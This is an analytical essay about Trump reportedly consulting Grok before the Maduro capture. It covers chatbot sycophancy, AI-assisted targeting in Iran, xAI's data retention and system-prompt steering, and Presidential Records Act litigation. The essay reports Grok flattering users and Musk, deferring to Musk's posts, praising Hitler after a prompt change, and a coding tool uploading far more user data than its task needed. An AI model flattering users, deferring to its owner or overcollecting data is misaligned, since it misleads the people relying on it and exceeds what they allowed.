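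Chennamkulath explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that nobody had properly updated the military's record of the Minab site after it became a school. A human analyst with the same record might well have made the same mistake. But O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the US and Israeli militaries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of an AI platform called Maven. At that pace, people had little time to notice that a building had become a school.

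The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could work if the software compares old records with new images, but it wouldn't help much if the software checked one outdated record against another.

As AFP noted, neither case establishes a role for Grok. The House letter doesn't name the chatbot that misread the manifest. It first attributes the school strike partly to "artificial-intelligence technology", but on the next page raises the possibility that the children died because of "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". Bloomberg's reported findings concern a targeting system rather than a chatbot. The military's reported use of a government version of Grok makes a connection conceivable, but nobody has reported one.

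The ship case is the better comparison with Trump's question because it involved one person asking a chatbot about something he couldn't easily check himself. The school case is more useful for understanding what happens when officials rely on AI to work faster than they can review its results.

### Human advisers flatter and err too

A few days before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Vice President Dick Cheney predicted on television that Iraqis would greet American soldiers as liberators. Grok reportedly made much the same forecast about Venezuela. Cheney had decades of experience and access to secret intelligence, yet he told the public very little about what the occupation would be like. An argument that a president should rely only on human advisers needs a reason to expect them to do better next time.

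Some of the research supports this defence. Even the human advisers in the sycophancy study endorsed what people had done 39 percent of the time, and their critical answers came from columnists and strangers on Reddit, who, unlike a president's staff, had nothing to lose. Payne compares GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate its opponents to the wishful thinking of governments before the First World War. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed in Iran, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

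Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with military victory. He said the targeting systems did not assess whether more strikes would bring success. A person had to ask that question separately.

Models have also improved so quickly that some of the criticism is out of date. Jensen and colleagues tested models from 2024. In about a year, chatbots went from forecasting much worse than professional forecasters to nearly matching them. But better forecasting doesn't necessarily make a chatbot less sycophantic. Companies can measure forecasting errors and have a strong incentive to correct them, whereas users give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them.

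Rapid improvement also makes it harder to know how much to trust a chatbot. A president who has worked with a general for three years knows when the general tends to be too optimistic. But the model behind a chatbot can change every few months while the name stays the same, so the version of Grok that was right about Maduro in December might not be the one that answers a question about Cuba in June. The newer version may well be better, but the older one's success is only indirect evidence of that.

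### What careful use would look like

Jensen and colleagues recommend that governments test a model on the specific task before they use it, keep testing as new versions come out, and teach users about its limits. In Trump's case, this would mean testing Grok on past interventions and on current events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The past cases would be the weaker test, because Grok's training data probably includes their outcomes.

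*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) calls for significant caution about using language models in foreign policy and proposes that researchers stop a simulation just before a possible escalation and run it several times to see whether the model consistently chooses force. A president's staff could similarly ask a chatbot a real question several times. If Grok predicted celebrations in ten conversations out of ten but a stable government in only five, they would learn that the second prediction was much less certain than it sounded.

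The staff should also write the questions, because Trump's own wording might reveal the answer he was hoping for. Before the raid, they could have asked:

- What is the chance that most people in Venezuela will tell a pollster within a month that they support the capture?
- What is the chance of the same result if Maduro leaves under a deal instead?
- How likely is fighting between Venezuelan forces if the army stays united, and how likely is it if the army splits?
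- What are the five most likely ways for the operation to go badly, and how probable is each?
- Which sources support these answers, and when did they come out?

The first four questions ask for probabilities, so the staff could score many of the answers later. The second also asks the chatbot to compare the raid with an alternative, which the question TIME reported did not do. The last would give an analyst something to check. The officers who planned to stop the Chinese ship apparently had no such check until late in the process. The staff could put the same questions to several good systems, but adding more systems doesn't always help. In the summer contest at Metaculus, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

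Intelligence analysts should write down their own estimates before they see the chatbot's, so that they don't adjust their numbers to match. If the estimates differ, they can look for the reason, which may be a secret report that the chatbot couldn't read or a poll that the analysts missed. After a year, the White House would have dozens of scored forecasts from both, and Trump would have a much better basis for calling Grok ingenious than one correct answer about Maduro.

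## Who could see the question and who could shape the answer?

If Trump used the ordinary version of Grok, xAI stored his question on its servers, and some of its employees had permission to read it. The company could also change how Grok answered political questions, and had done so several times in 2025. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone at xAI read Trump's question or shaped the answer.

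### Where a prompt goes

Grok runs on xAI's servers, not on the user's phone, so the app sends each prompt there over the internet and receives the answer back. Encryption stops a stranger on the same Wi-Fi from reading the prompt on its way, but the servers need the readable text to answer it. If Grok searches the web or X, it also turns the question into search terms, perhaps "Maduro approval rating".

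xAI then keeps a copy. xAI (2025) set out its practice in a list of answers for consumers, which it posted in May 2025 and still had on its website in June 2026. It has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, as SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) shows, and SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* gives the equivalent rules for business customers.

| Kind of chat | How long the company keeps it | Whether it trains models on it |
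|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, logged in | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Private Chat | Up to 30 days | No |
| Business account | Up to 30 days, unless otherwise agreed | No |

The company can keep consumer chats longer for safety, security or legal reasons. ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* counts clauses similar to the 30-day deletion promise at 275 of 352 platforms.

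Trump probably questioned Grok between 1 and 19 December, 15 to 33 days before the capture. If the meeting took place after 3 December, the 30-day retention period had not ended by the day of the capture. A copy of the conversation could therefore still have been on xAI's servers, even if Trump used Private Chat or an aide deleted the conversation as soon as Musk left.

xAI allowed "a limited number" of authorised employees to review consumers' conversations. They could do so to improve the model, investigate security incidents or misuse, and meet legal obligations. Users also gave the company very broad rights over what they typed. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect in June, it could store, publish and "display in public forums" their prompts and Grok's answers, for any purpose. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* dates the next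 version to 5 November, so that one applied in December. The changes it lists concern xAI's online encyclopedia and users' rights to sue. The same clauses on prompts and answers appear in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), from April, so they almost certainly applied at the time of the meeting.

A user who accepts a clause letting xAI publish conversations has no contractual promise that the company will keep a question secret, and xAI explicitly asked people not to put sensitive information in their prompts. Companies' lawyers tend to write such clauses as broadly as they can, so the right to publish doesn't mean xAI would ever have published this conversation.

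An employee who came across the Venezuela question might not have found it unusual. US forces had been striking boats for months, and many people must have been asking chatbots what would happen if Trump went after Maduro. Trump's prompt would have looked much like theirs unless something connected it to him.

Trump's name on the account would have identified him as the person asking. Technical data might have done so too. In its December 2024 privacy policy, xAI (2024) said it automatically collected data including the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, as well as device type, approximate location and time of visit. A White House IP address would have suggested that the question came from there. If Musk had handed Trump his own phone, the record would have shown Musk's account and perhaps only a mobile network in Washington. xAI's terms forbid people to make their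 accounts available to anyone else, though Musk was unlikely to enforce that rule against himself.

Trump could also have used Grok inside X, which had separate terms, so outsiders can't tell which company's rules applied to his question. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compares X's November 2024 terms, still in force at the time of the meeting, with a version that took effect on 15 January 2026 and covered AI prompts and outputs.

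A shared link is one of the likelier ways for a chat to leak, and it doesn't require a curious employee. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that conversations users had shared by link were appearing in Google search results, apparently without the users' knowledge. One contained detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. Trump's chat would have been at risk this way only if someone in the room had pressed the share button, perhaps to send him a copy.

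A different failure became public in July 2026. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) described a test in which Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a user's data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. A coding tool that reads files on a computer is very different from a chat window, so this case is weak evidence about Trump's conversation, but it shows that a company can collect more data than users think they are sending.

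Using a rival chatbot wouldn't have solved the problem. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six other American developers and warned about the security risk of keeping chats indefinitely. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, King answered "Absolutely yes" when asked whether users should worry about their privacy. The researchers' advice was for ordinary people with medical or family secrets, and it applies much more strongly to a president.

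### What a closed network would have changed

A government can avoid most of this by running a model on its own classified network. The company supplies the software, but the prompts stay on computers that only people with security clearance can use. Government staff can record who asked what and switch off web searches so that no search terms leave the network.

xAI was building such a version. It had signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, and in September it agreed to sell Grok to civilian agencies for 42 cents each. xAI has separate terms for federal customers, which government contracting officers can review. But buying Grok on government terms doesn't by itself put it on a classified network. The Pentagon announced only on 22 December that it would add xAI's models to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, early in the new year. By early March, Fortune (2026) could report that xAI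 had a deal to use Grok in classified systems.

Trump likely used a commercial version of Grok, because the meeting probably took place before either of these steps. xAI could have brought a special version to the Oval Office, but Raskin and Garcia's word "unsecured" was still a reasonable guess.

xAI apparently expects some officials to use the consumer product. Its April 2026 terms include an exception for government bodies that use Grok "in your official capacity" and can't legally accept the usual rules on where to bring a lawsuit. The exception is about courts, and the clauses on staff review and xAI's use of prompts apply to officials as well.

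### What the question gave away

By mid-December, anyone who followed the news knew Trump might attack Venezuela, so asking how Venezuelans would react to an attack would have revealed very little.

The word "capture" was more sensitive because Trump had other options, such as bombing army bases, hitting drug laboratories or waiting for the blockade to work. A reader who knew the question came from him would have learned that he was interested in seizing Maduro alive, which requires a small team, a precise location and surprise.

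Maduro surely already knew he was a target, so the question would only have added to his fear. It also gave no date or place, at least as TIME reported it. Trump might have revealed much more in the hours of conversation around it, for example by telling Grok his plans and asking for its opinion.

The administration didn't tell Congress about the raid beforehand, and Trump said this was because Congress leaks. If he was that worried about secrecy, it is hard to see why he would ask a commercial chatbot about the idea in front of its owner. Perhaps he didn't think of a chat as telling anyone. Bot Mutiny describes the December meeting as "clandestine", but even if it was kept off the president's schedule, the questions would still have gone to xAI's servers.

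Trump isn't always guarded about security. On the walk that opens TIME's profile, he told Cortellessa that a military complex under the new ballroom would go six storeys down, and held up his hands to show the thickness of the glass.

Advance knowledge of the raid was also worth money. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had charged a US soldier with using classified information to profit from bets on a prediction market. House Judiciary Democrats say the soldier placed large bets on Polymarket that Maduro would fall. They state this as fact but cite only the announcement of the charges.

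Someone might take that risk because the profit could be large. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Maduro loses power by the end of January and costs 10 cents because traders think there is a 10 percent chance of that. A person with $10,000 can buy 100,000 contracts. Someone who knows that the raid will happen and succeed can expect $100,000 back.

Trump's question would have been a weaker tip. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an xAI employee saw it, knew who had asked, and raised his own estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent. His contracts would then be worth $30,000 on average, three times the $10,000 he paid, but he would lose everything seven times out of ten. His bet could also push up the price on Polymarket, which is public, so Maduro's security service could see it.

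The soldier's case mainly shows that a leak need not involve a foreign spy. It also slightly weakens the argument for closed networks, since the soldier allegedly misused information that the military had entrusted to people with clearance. The case has nothing to do with Grok, and nobody has accused an xAI employee of betting on the raid.

Musk heard the question, as did the official who later described the meeting to TIME. If Trump had already told Musk about the plan, the question revealed nothing new to him. If not, Musk learned from it that the president was thinking about a capture, and no privacy setting could have prevented that. Neither Trump nor Musk has said what Musk knew.

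### How an owner can steer a chatbot

xAI has three main ways to change Grok's answers. It can change the training, by choosing different texts or rewarding different answers. This takes a lot of time and computing power, and outsiders have trouble detecting it. It can change the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An employee can do that in minutes. Or it can change where Grok searches and which results it trusts.

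Most of the documented cases involve the system prompt. In February 2025, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking. He said Musk was not involved and that xAI had reversed the change once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

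This is probably the most relevant case for Trump, even though it was brief and happened ten months before the meeting. He reportedly spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. An instruction like that one would have removed some of the criticism from the answers, and he would have had no way to tell. The answers about his legacy were arguably easier to steer this way than the one about Venezuela.

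On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about baseball, software and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the killing of white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt in the early morning, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

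Grok's next big failure followed a change that xAI did authorise. Musk had complained that Grok was too politically correct and talked of using it to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", a plan to change the training itself. In early July xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later, blaming a faulty update rather than the underlying model. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok copy the tone and views of X users' posts, including extremist ones.

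Raskin and Garcia prefer an explanation Grok generated that credited "Elon's recent tweaks" for Grok's new freedom to attack people with Jewish surnames. But a chatbot has no special access to information about its engineers' recent changes, and Grok may have picked this up from users' posts. xAI's own account is better evidence, and it is fairly damning because it means a few lines of instructions could make a product with millions of users praise Hitler.

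Grok 4 came out the day after those posts. When users asked for its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage this. If that explanation is right, nobody at xAI had told Grok to defer to Musk, and an owner can influence a chatbot's answers unintentionally by being famous and posting a lot.

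In November 2025, a few weeks before Trump asked it about Venezuela, Grok started praising Musk absurdly. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and The New Republic's *Musk’s AI Bot Says He’s the Best at Drinking Pee* collected cruder examples. Users suspected that an update had caused the praise. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with their prompts, and the posts disappeared.

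xAI's explanations in these cases have something in common, which is that responsibility falls on a new employee, an unknown employee, a faulty update, the model's own reasoning or the users. Some of this is surely true. Deliberate steering by a clever owner would also look different, because he wouldn't want Grok to raise South Africa in a conversation about baseball. Users caught these changes because the results were ridiculous. They would have had a much harder time noticing a small change in how Grok described the risks of a military operation.

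Musk has sometimes intervened publicly to change Grok's answers. In July 2025 a user posted a Grok answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The New York Times described the episode that September in an analysis of how he had changed the chatbot.

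### How far Grok leans

For the same analysis, the Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion.

Others compared Grok with its rivals and found less to worry about. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI software, gave several chatbots 2,500 political statements that July and placed Grok 4 to the right of most of them, though still left of centre. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether chatbots respond equally well to matching requests from the left and the right. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, slightly above Anthropic's own models and well above GPT-5's 89 percent. Anthropic competes with xAI and had no reason to favour Grok, although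 it used one of its own models to score the responses.

These results make it hard to portray Grok in late 2025 as a mouthpiece for the American right, but they don't settle much about Venezuela. None of the three tests was about capturing a foreign leader, and a chatbot can be fair about taxes while relying too heavily on exiles for its view of Venezuela. The tests also measured particular versions of Grok, so a change to the system prompt the following week could have made any of the results out of date.

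### What Musk stood to gain

Musk had several interests, and they didn't all favor the same answer from Grok. Raskin and Garcia stress China, because Tesla does business there and Beijing supported Maduro. But an owner who wanted to please Beijing would have had Grok warn Trump against capturing Maduro, and the answer TIME reported did nearly the opposite.

The China argument is stronger as a worry that Musk might have passed on what he heard. No evidence suggests that he did, and he had a strong reason not to. SpaceX launches American spy satellites, and betraying a US operation would have put that business at risk.

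Musk's personal feelings fit the answer much better. He and Maduro had traded insults since Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, when Musk called Maduro a dictator and Maduro challenged him to a fight. Musk's companies could also expect more business in a friendlier Venezuela. Within days of the raid, SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, offered Venezuelans a month of free access. But Venezuela was a small, poor market with damaged infrastructure, and was unlikely to make much difference to one of the richest men in the world.

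His most plausible interest was in selling Grok. He spent hours with the most important customer in government, and an answer that pleased Trump was more useful to him than any particular policy on Venezuela. He didn't need to rig anything to get one, since chatbots tend to side with the user. He could also have suggested questions that Grok would handle well, or moved on when an answer was dull, as people do when they demonstrate a product.

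If the meeting was partly meant to sell Grok to the government, it succeeded. On 12 January, nine days after the capture, Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would go onto the Pentagon's networks. In late February the government ended its contracts with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. The government turned to xAI, OpenAI and Google instead. Grok has since spread to civilian services. According to *Trump Used Grok on Maduro Before US Capture Operation* (Chen, 2026), America.gov, a portal the administration launched in September, runs on Grok and Google's Gemini.

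One conversation doesn't account for all of this. xAI had its Pentagon contract five months before the December meeting, and it gained from Anthropic's quarrel with the government, which had nothing to do with Venezuela. But a president who thinks Grok is ingenious is unlikely to object when his officials want to buy more of it.

### Grok in the Iran war

The fullest official account of what the military does with Grok came out in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over gas turbines that power a data centre near Memphis and, it says, pollute mostly Black neighbourhoods. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that cutting the power would endanger national security, according to AFP's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (L'Orient Today, 2026).

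Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wrote in a sworn statement that the military relied on "derivatives of" xAI's commercial products, known as the Grok Gov Model, according to Asia Times. The model worked inside Maven, the targeting platform that the US used in Iran, and he credited it with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes him listing more routine uses too, including writing reports, forecasting supply needs and managing personnel. Another use he listed, "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", means looking at a situation from the enemy's side, which is fairly close to what answering Trump's question about Venezuela required.

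Grok was one part of a larger system built by Palantir, as Control Plane's *The Pentagon Used xAI's Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026) explains. Several headlines nonetheless described it as a chatbot that bombed Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. A language model may have summarised reports or answered officers' questions about that picture. The quoted parts of Stanley's statement don't make clear how much the model contributed to choosing targets.

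Stanley may have overstated it. If he meant the first 96 hours of the war, that period ended in early March, days after the break with Anthropic, and the government acknowledged that month that it was still using Claude in Iran. He also wrote his statement to help keep xAI's data centre running, which gave him a strong incentive to make Grok sound indispensable. The Justice Department went further and called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security", according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. The department said only three advanced models, including Grok, were suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks.

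That statement is good evidence of how much Musk now matters to the government. When residents complained about his turbines, the Justice Department sided with his company in court. The statement is much weaker evidence about December 2025, when the Pentagon had not yet put Grok on its platform. The military's trust in a government version also doesn't show that the commercial version was safe for Trump to share confidential information with.

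### Was the answer about Venezuela steered?

Nobody has found an instruction, leaked message or former employee's account suggesting that xAI told Grok what to say about Maduro. The company had no obvious way to know that Trump would ask about him, unless Musk planned the conversation. A general change to Grok's answers about Venezuela would have affected every user, and some would probably have noticed.

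If Musk influenced the answer, he most likely did so by accident. If Grok had gone back to looking up his opinions, it would have found years of posts attacking Maduro. A wider search of X would have turned up many Venezuelans abroad who felt the same. Either could have made the forecast slightly more optimistic.

Most chatbots would probably have given much the same answer as Grok, because Maduro's unpopularity made the forecast easy. Grok would have given this answer whether or not someone had steered it, so the answer can't show whether anyone did.

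If Grok had predicted that the capture would lead to civil war, or that it would bring democracy within months, that would have been stronger evidence of steering, because other chatbots might not have agreed. Steering could also have worked by omission, if xAI had trained Grok to play down the drawbacks of American military action. The reported answer leaves out those drawbacks, but Trump didn't ask about them.

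xAI could test this fairly easily if it still has the December model, the system prompt and a log of any searches. It could ask the same question a hundred times with the original instructions and a hundred times with neutral ones, then do it again without access to X, and compare the answers. Outsiders could attempt a rougher version with the system prompts that xAI publishes, but they would need to know which version Trump used and exactly what he asked.

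## Must the chats be kept as presidential records?

The Venezuela exchange almost certainly has to be kept if the Presidential Records Act is valid. This 1978 law makes a president's official records public property and requires him to preserve them. But the Trump administration has declared the Act unconstitutional, and the court order that now enforces it doesn't bind Trump himself. The order may not protect a chat that exists only on his phone or on Musk's.

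### What counts as a record

Congress passed the Act after Watergate, when it had to fight Richard Nixon for his White House tapes. Judge John Bates, who is hearing two lawsuits over the Act, explained how it works in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). Something is a presidential record if it meets three conditions:

- It is documentary material, which includes electronic files.
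- The president, his immediate staff, or an adviser in the Executive Office of the President (the offices that serve him directly) created or received it.
- They did so in the course of activities that relate to his official or ceremonial duties or affect how he carries them out.

The Act does not cover personal records, such as diaries and campaign papers. These must be "of a purely private or nonpublic character" and have no bearing on the president's duties, according to the definition quoted in a letter to the White House from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2026). The president himself decides which records are personal. His discretion is essentially unreviewable, according to Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, a legal analysis that otherwise defends the Act.

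The president must preserve whatever is official and make sure that his deliberations and decisions are "adequately documented". He can destroy a record only if it no longer has administrative, historical, informational or evidentiary value, and only after getting the written views of the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives. If the Archivist thinks Congress may have a special interest in the record, he notifies Congress, and the president must wait at least 60 days. The president can then destroy it unless Congress passes a law to stop him.

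Raskin and Garcia somewhat overstated the rule when they told Trump that his chats "legally must be preserved for posterity". A question about capturing a foreign president has historical value, but an earlier appeals court ruling lets the president decide whether a record has such value. Nobody has reported that Trump asked to destroy anything from the December meeting.

### Three prompts

The question TIME reported, about how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture, easily meets all three conditions if Trump or an aide entered it. It concerned a military operation that only the president could order, so it related to his duties whether he was planning the raid or just curious. Grok's answer also counts, because the Act covers what a president receives and what he creates.

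Bates wrote that the text of the Act has no exception for informal conversations. He was responding to the government's lawyers, who had argued that Congress can't have meant to cover informal conversations such as text messages. His opinion doesn't discuss chatbots, but it is hard to see why a casual question typed to Grok would deserve less protection than one texted to an aide.

If Trump spoke to Grok aloud, the case is a little harder, because speech becomes documentary material only once recorded. Voice chatbots normally save a transcript, which would count. If Grok didn't, Trump could still have had a duty to have the exchange written down, provided it formed part of his deliberations.

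A question about Trump's legacy could be private or official. "Will historians like me?" sounds private, but "What should I do before 2029 so that historians like me?" is official because it is about how he should use his office, even though vanity may have prompted it. Many of the questions he asked during those hours were probably between the two, such as a request to compare his economic record with Ronald Reagan's. The words "purely private" are a reason to keep such questions, but Trump makes the first decision and a court is unlikely to overrule him on a single chat.

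Trump couldn't withhold the whole conversation over the private questions, because the definition of a record includes "any reasonably segregable portion" of a document. An archivist could keep the exchange about Venezuela and leave out a private one about golf, for example. That would comply with the Act, but it might remove earlier remarks that could have influenced Grok's answer.

The third case is a question that Musk typed on his own phone. Musk had left the government in May 2025, so in December he was a visitor, and the Act doesn't cover visitors' papers. If he asked Grok about Venezuela out of his own curiosity, the exchange wasn't a presidential record, even though he was in the Oval Office.

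If Musk typed the question at Trump's request and then showed him the answer, Trump arguably created the prompt by dictating it and received the answer by reading it. A friend's letter about Venezuela becomes a presidential record when it reaches the president, even though the friend doesn't work for the government. But the letter stays with the president, while Musk would have left with his phone. It is unclear whether a president has "received" something that a visitor shows him and then takes home.

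Under a 2014 law, White House staff who use a non-official messaging account for official business must copy the message to an official account or forward it to one within 20 days. This rule fits Grok badly, because it covers systems that people use to communicate with each other, and a chatbot is not a person. The general duty to preserve records still applies to a chat with Grok, but it comes without a deadline or a simple instruction for aides.

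### The administration's case against the Act

On 1 April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the whole Act was invalid and that Trump "need not further comply" with it, as quoted in Law & Crime's *'Established a substantial risk'*. The office also criticised attempts to hold a former president criminally liable for how he handled records, and referred to the dismissed case over classified documents at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home.

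Its main argument is that Congress had no power to pass the Act. Congress can legislate only under powers that the Constitution gives it, and the office considered and rejected four possible bases for the Act: overseeing the executive branch, preserving documents, spending money, and helping the president carry out the laws.

The office also argued that the Act intrudes on the president's independence. It said that advisers may hold back candid or unpopular advice if they expect the public to read it one day, that sensitive material may be released by accident, and that record-keeping takes up time staff could spend helping the president. The office relied heavily on *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court told lower courts to be more careful about congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers.

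Presidents treated their papers as private property for most of the country's existence, which gives the administration's position some historical support. White House counsel David Warrington told staff in a memo that the presidency had managed for 200 years without such interference from Congress, according to Good Morning America.

The worry about candour is also reasonable, but it is a weak argument in this case. A president who knows historians will read his chats may not ask the naive question he most needs to ask. However, Trump reportedly questioned Grok in front of its owner, and if he used the commercial version, xAI's staff could have read the conversation that week. The prospect of a historian reading it in the 2030s probably would not have inhibited him.

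### Nixon's case and Bates's answer

The Supreme Court dealt with many of these objections in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). Congress had passed a law in 1974 to take control of Nixon's tapes and papers before he could destroy them, and Nixon sued. The Court upheld the law. It reasoned that executive branch archivists would hold the material, which was less intrusive than giving it to Congress, and that advisers could speak candidly without a promise of permanent secrecy. It also thought that a new president shouldn't have to depend on "happenstance or the whim of a prior President" to learn what the government had done.

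The Office of Legal Counsel gave two reasons not to follow that decision. First, the 1974 law covered one president's papers in an extraordinary scandal, while the 1978 Act covers every president's. Second, the office argued that even if that difference isn't enough, the Court decided Nixon's case wrongly.

Just Security replies to the first reason that Congress can't easily save records if it has to wait until a president starts destroying them. It adds that even Nixon never claimed Congress lacked the power to pass the 1974 law. That makes the office's main argument look eccentric, but it also means the Court had less need to examine it in 1977.

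Bates called Nixon's case "highly informative" but held that it did not control the outcome, because the two laws differ. American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued, went further, claiming that the Supreme Court had "squarely rejected" the office's conclusion.

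Bates found the Act "likely constitutional" mostly on other grounds. The Constitution's Property Clause, which the Office of Legal Counsel never mentioned, lets Congress make rules for federal property. Courts have applied it to electricity from federal facilities and wild animals on federal land, so Bates saw no reason to exclude papers. What officials produce in their jobs generally belongs to the government, and the Act settles ownership before a new president writes anything, so he never owns the papers it supposedly takes from him.

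The property argument also works for chatbots, but it would need a different basis. The government's lawyers accepted that the paper and computers in the White House are federal property, but a chat between Musk's phone and xAI's servers uses neither. The argument would have to be that the chat is federal property because the president was doing his job when he asked the question.

Bates's second ground was Congress's power to pass laws that help the other branches do their work. The government's lawyers gave him no evidence of how much compliance would burden the White House. Presidents, including Trump in his first term, had complied for almost 50 years. The Office of Legal Counsel itself had told Congress in 1978 that the bill raised no substantial separation-of-powers problem.

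Bates seems to have the stronger argument. The administration is asking courts to discard a long-settled arrangement, and its lawyers skipped the most obvious source of Congress's power. But Bates was ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds a party while a lawsuit is pending, so he had to decide only whether the groups that sued were likely to win.

### Whom the order binds

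Bates issued the injunction on 20 May 2026, with a separate version for each of the two lawsuits. In the lawsuit brought by CREW and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, Bates (2026), in *Order*, directed four defendants to comply with the Act from 9 am on 26 May: Trump's chief of staff Susie Wiles, the White House Office, the vice president's office and the wider Executive Office of the President. The version for the American Historical Association and American Oversight has a longer list, reproduced by Law & Crime, that includes the National Security Council, the DOGE office and homeland security adviser Stephen Miller.

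Neither version binds Trump or Vice President JD Vance, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) also reported. Courts generally can't order a president to perform his official duties in a particular way. The Supreme Court has left open a narrow exception for duties that involve no discretion, but the appeals court above Bates has never tried to use it, and he didn't either. He also refused to make aides tell him if they knew Trump had destroyed records, because he thought such a requirement would be too intrusive and impossible to manage.

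Bates expected to protect many of Trump's records indirectly, because presidents pass documents on to their staff, and an aide who receives one from Trump has to keep it. This works better for a memo with the president's handwriting in the margin than for a chatbot conversation, which Trump might never send to anyone.

The administration's own rules had the same gap. On 2 April, the day after the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, Warrington told staff to keep preserving their work in any form, but he gave no rule for what the president creates. At a hearing on 13 May, the government conceded that records Trump makes on a personal device would typically have historical value and that White House systems would not save them automatically.

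There is some reason to think that Trump uses a messaging app whose messages disappear. In January 2026 he posted screenshots of texts from foreign leaders, including the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The screenshots suggested that he was using such an app, according to American Oversight's *Demanding Answers on Trump’s Apparent Use of Auto-Deleting, Signal-Like Messaging App* (2026). The group was asking the White House whether it had preserved the texts, and had not shown that the White House had failed to do so.

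How well the Act and the order protect the Venezuela exchange depends on who has a copy:

| Where the only copy is | Does the Act cover it? | Does the order bind the person who holds it? |
|---|---|---|
| An aide's phone or a White House computer | Yes | Yes |
| Trump's own phone or account | Yes | No |
| Musk's phone or account | Arguably, if he asked for Trump | No |

Even a chat that falls under the first row might not be preserved. The White House's head of information technology told the court that a database archives text messages from work phones. xAI normally stores Grok conversations on its own servers, so a system for archiving texts would probably miss them. Someone would have to export the chat or take screenshots to preserve it.

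The order covers chats from before it was issued. Bates told the defendants to "preserve and not destroy or delete presidential and vice presidential records" and set no starting date. A White House aide who still had a copy of the December conversation on 26 May has to keep it. Deleting an official chat in December would probably have been unlawful too, since the administration still accepted the Act then and had complied with it, as Bates put it, "without complaint". The chat was perhaps most at risk of deletion between 1 April, when the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act invalid, and 26 May, when Bates's order took effect.

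Bates also criticised Warrington's rule for text messages, which required staff to keep a text only if it contained information that existed nowhere else. An aide could summarise a text in a memo and then delete the text. Doing this with a Grok chat would destroy the most useful parts, which are Trump's wording, the earlier conversation and any warnings in the answer. A historian would learn no more from a memo that said "Grok expects celebrations" than from TIME's report.

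### The appeal

The administration appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The American Historical Association and the other groups filed their response on 19 August. A week later, 106 members of Congress filed a brief asking the court to uphold Bates's decision (Members of Congress, 2026). Raskin and Garcia helped lead that effort, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). They were therefore already defending the Act two months before the House letter, and TIME's report gave them a vivid example of what it protects.

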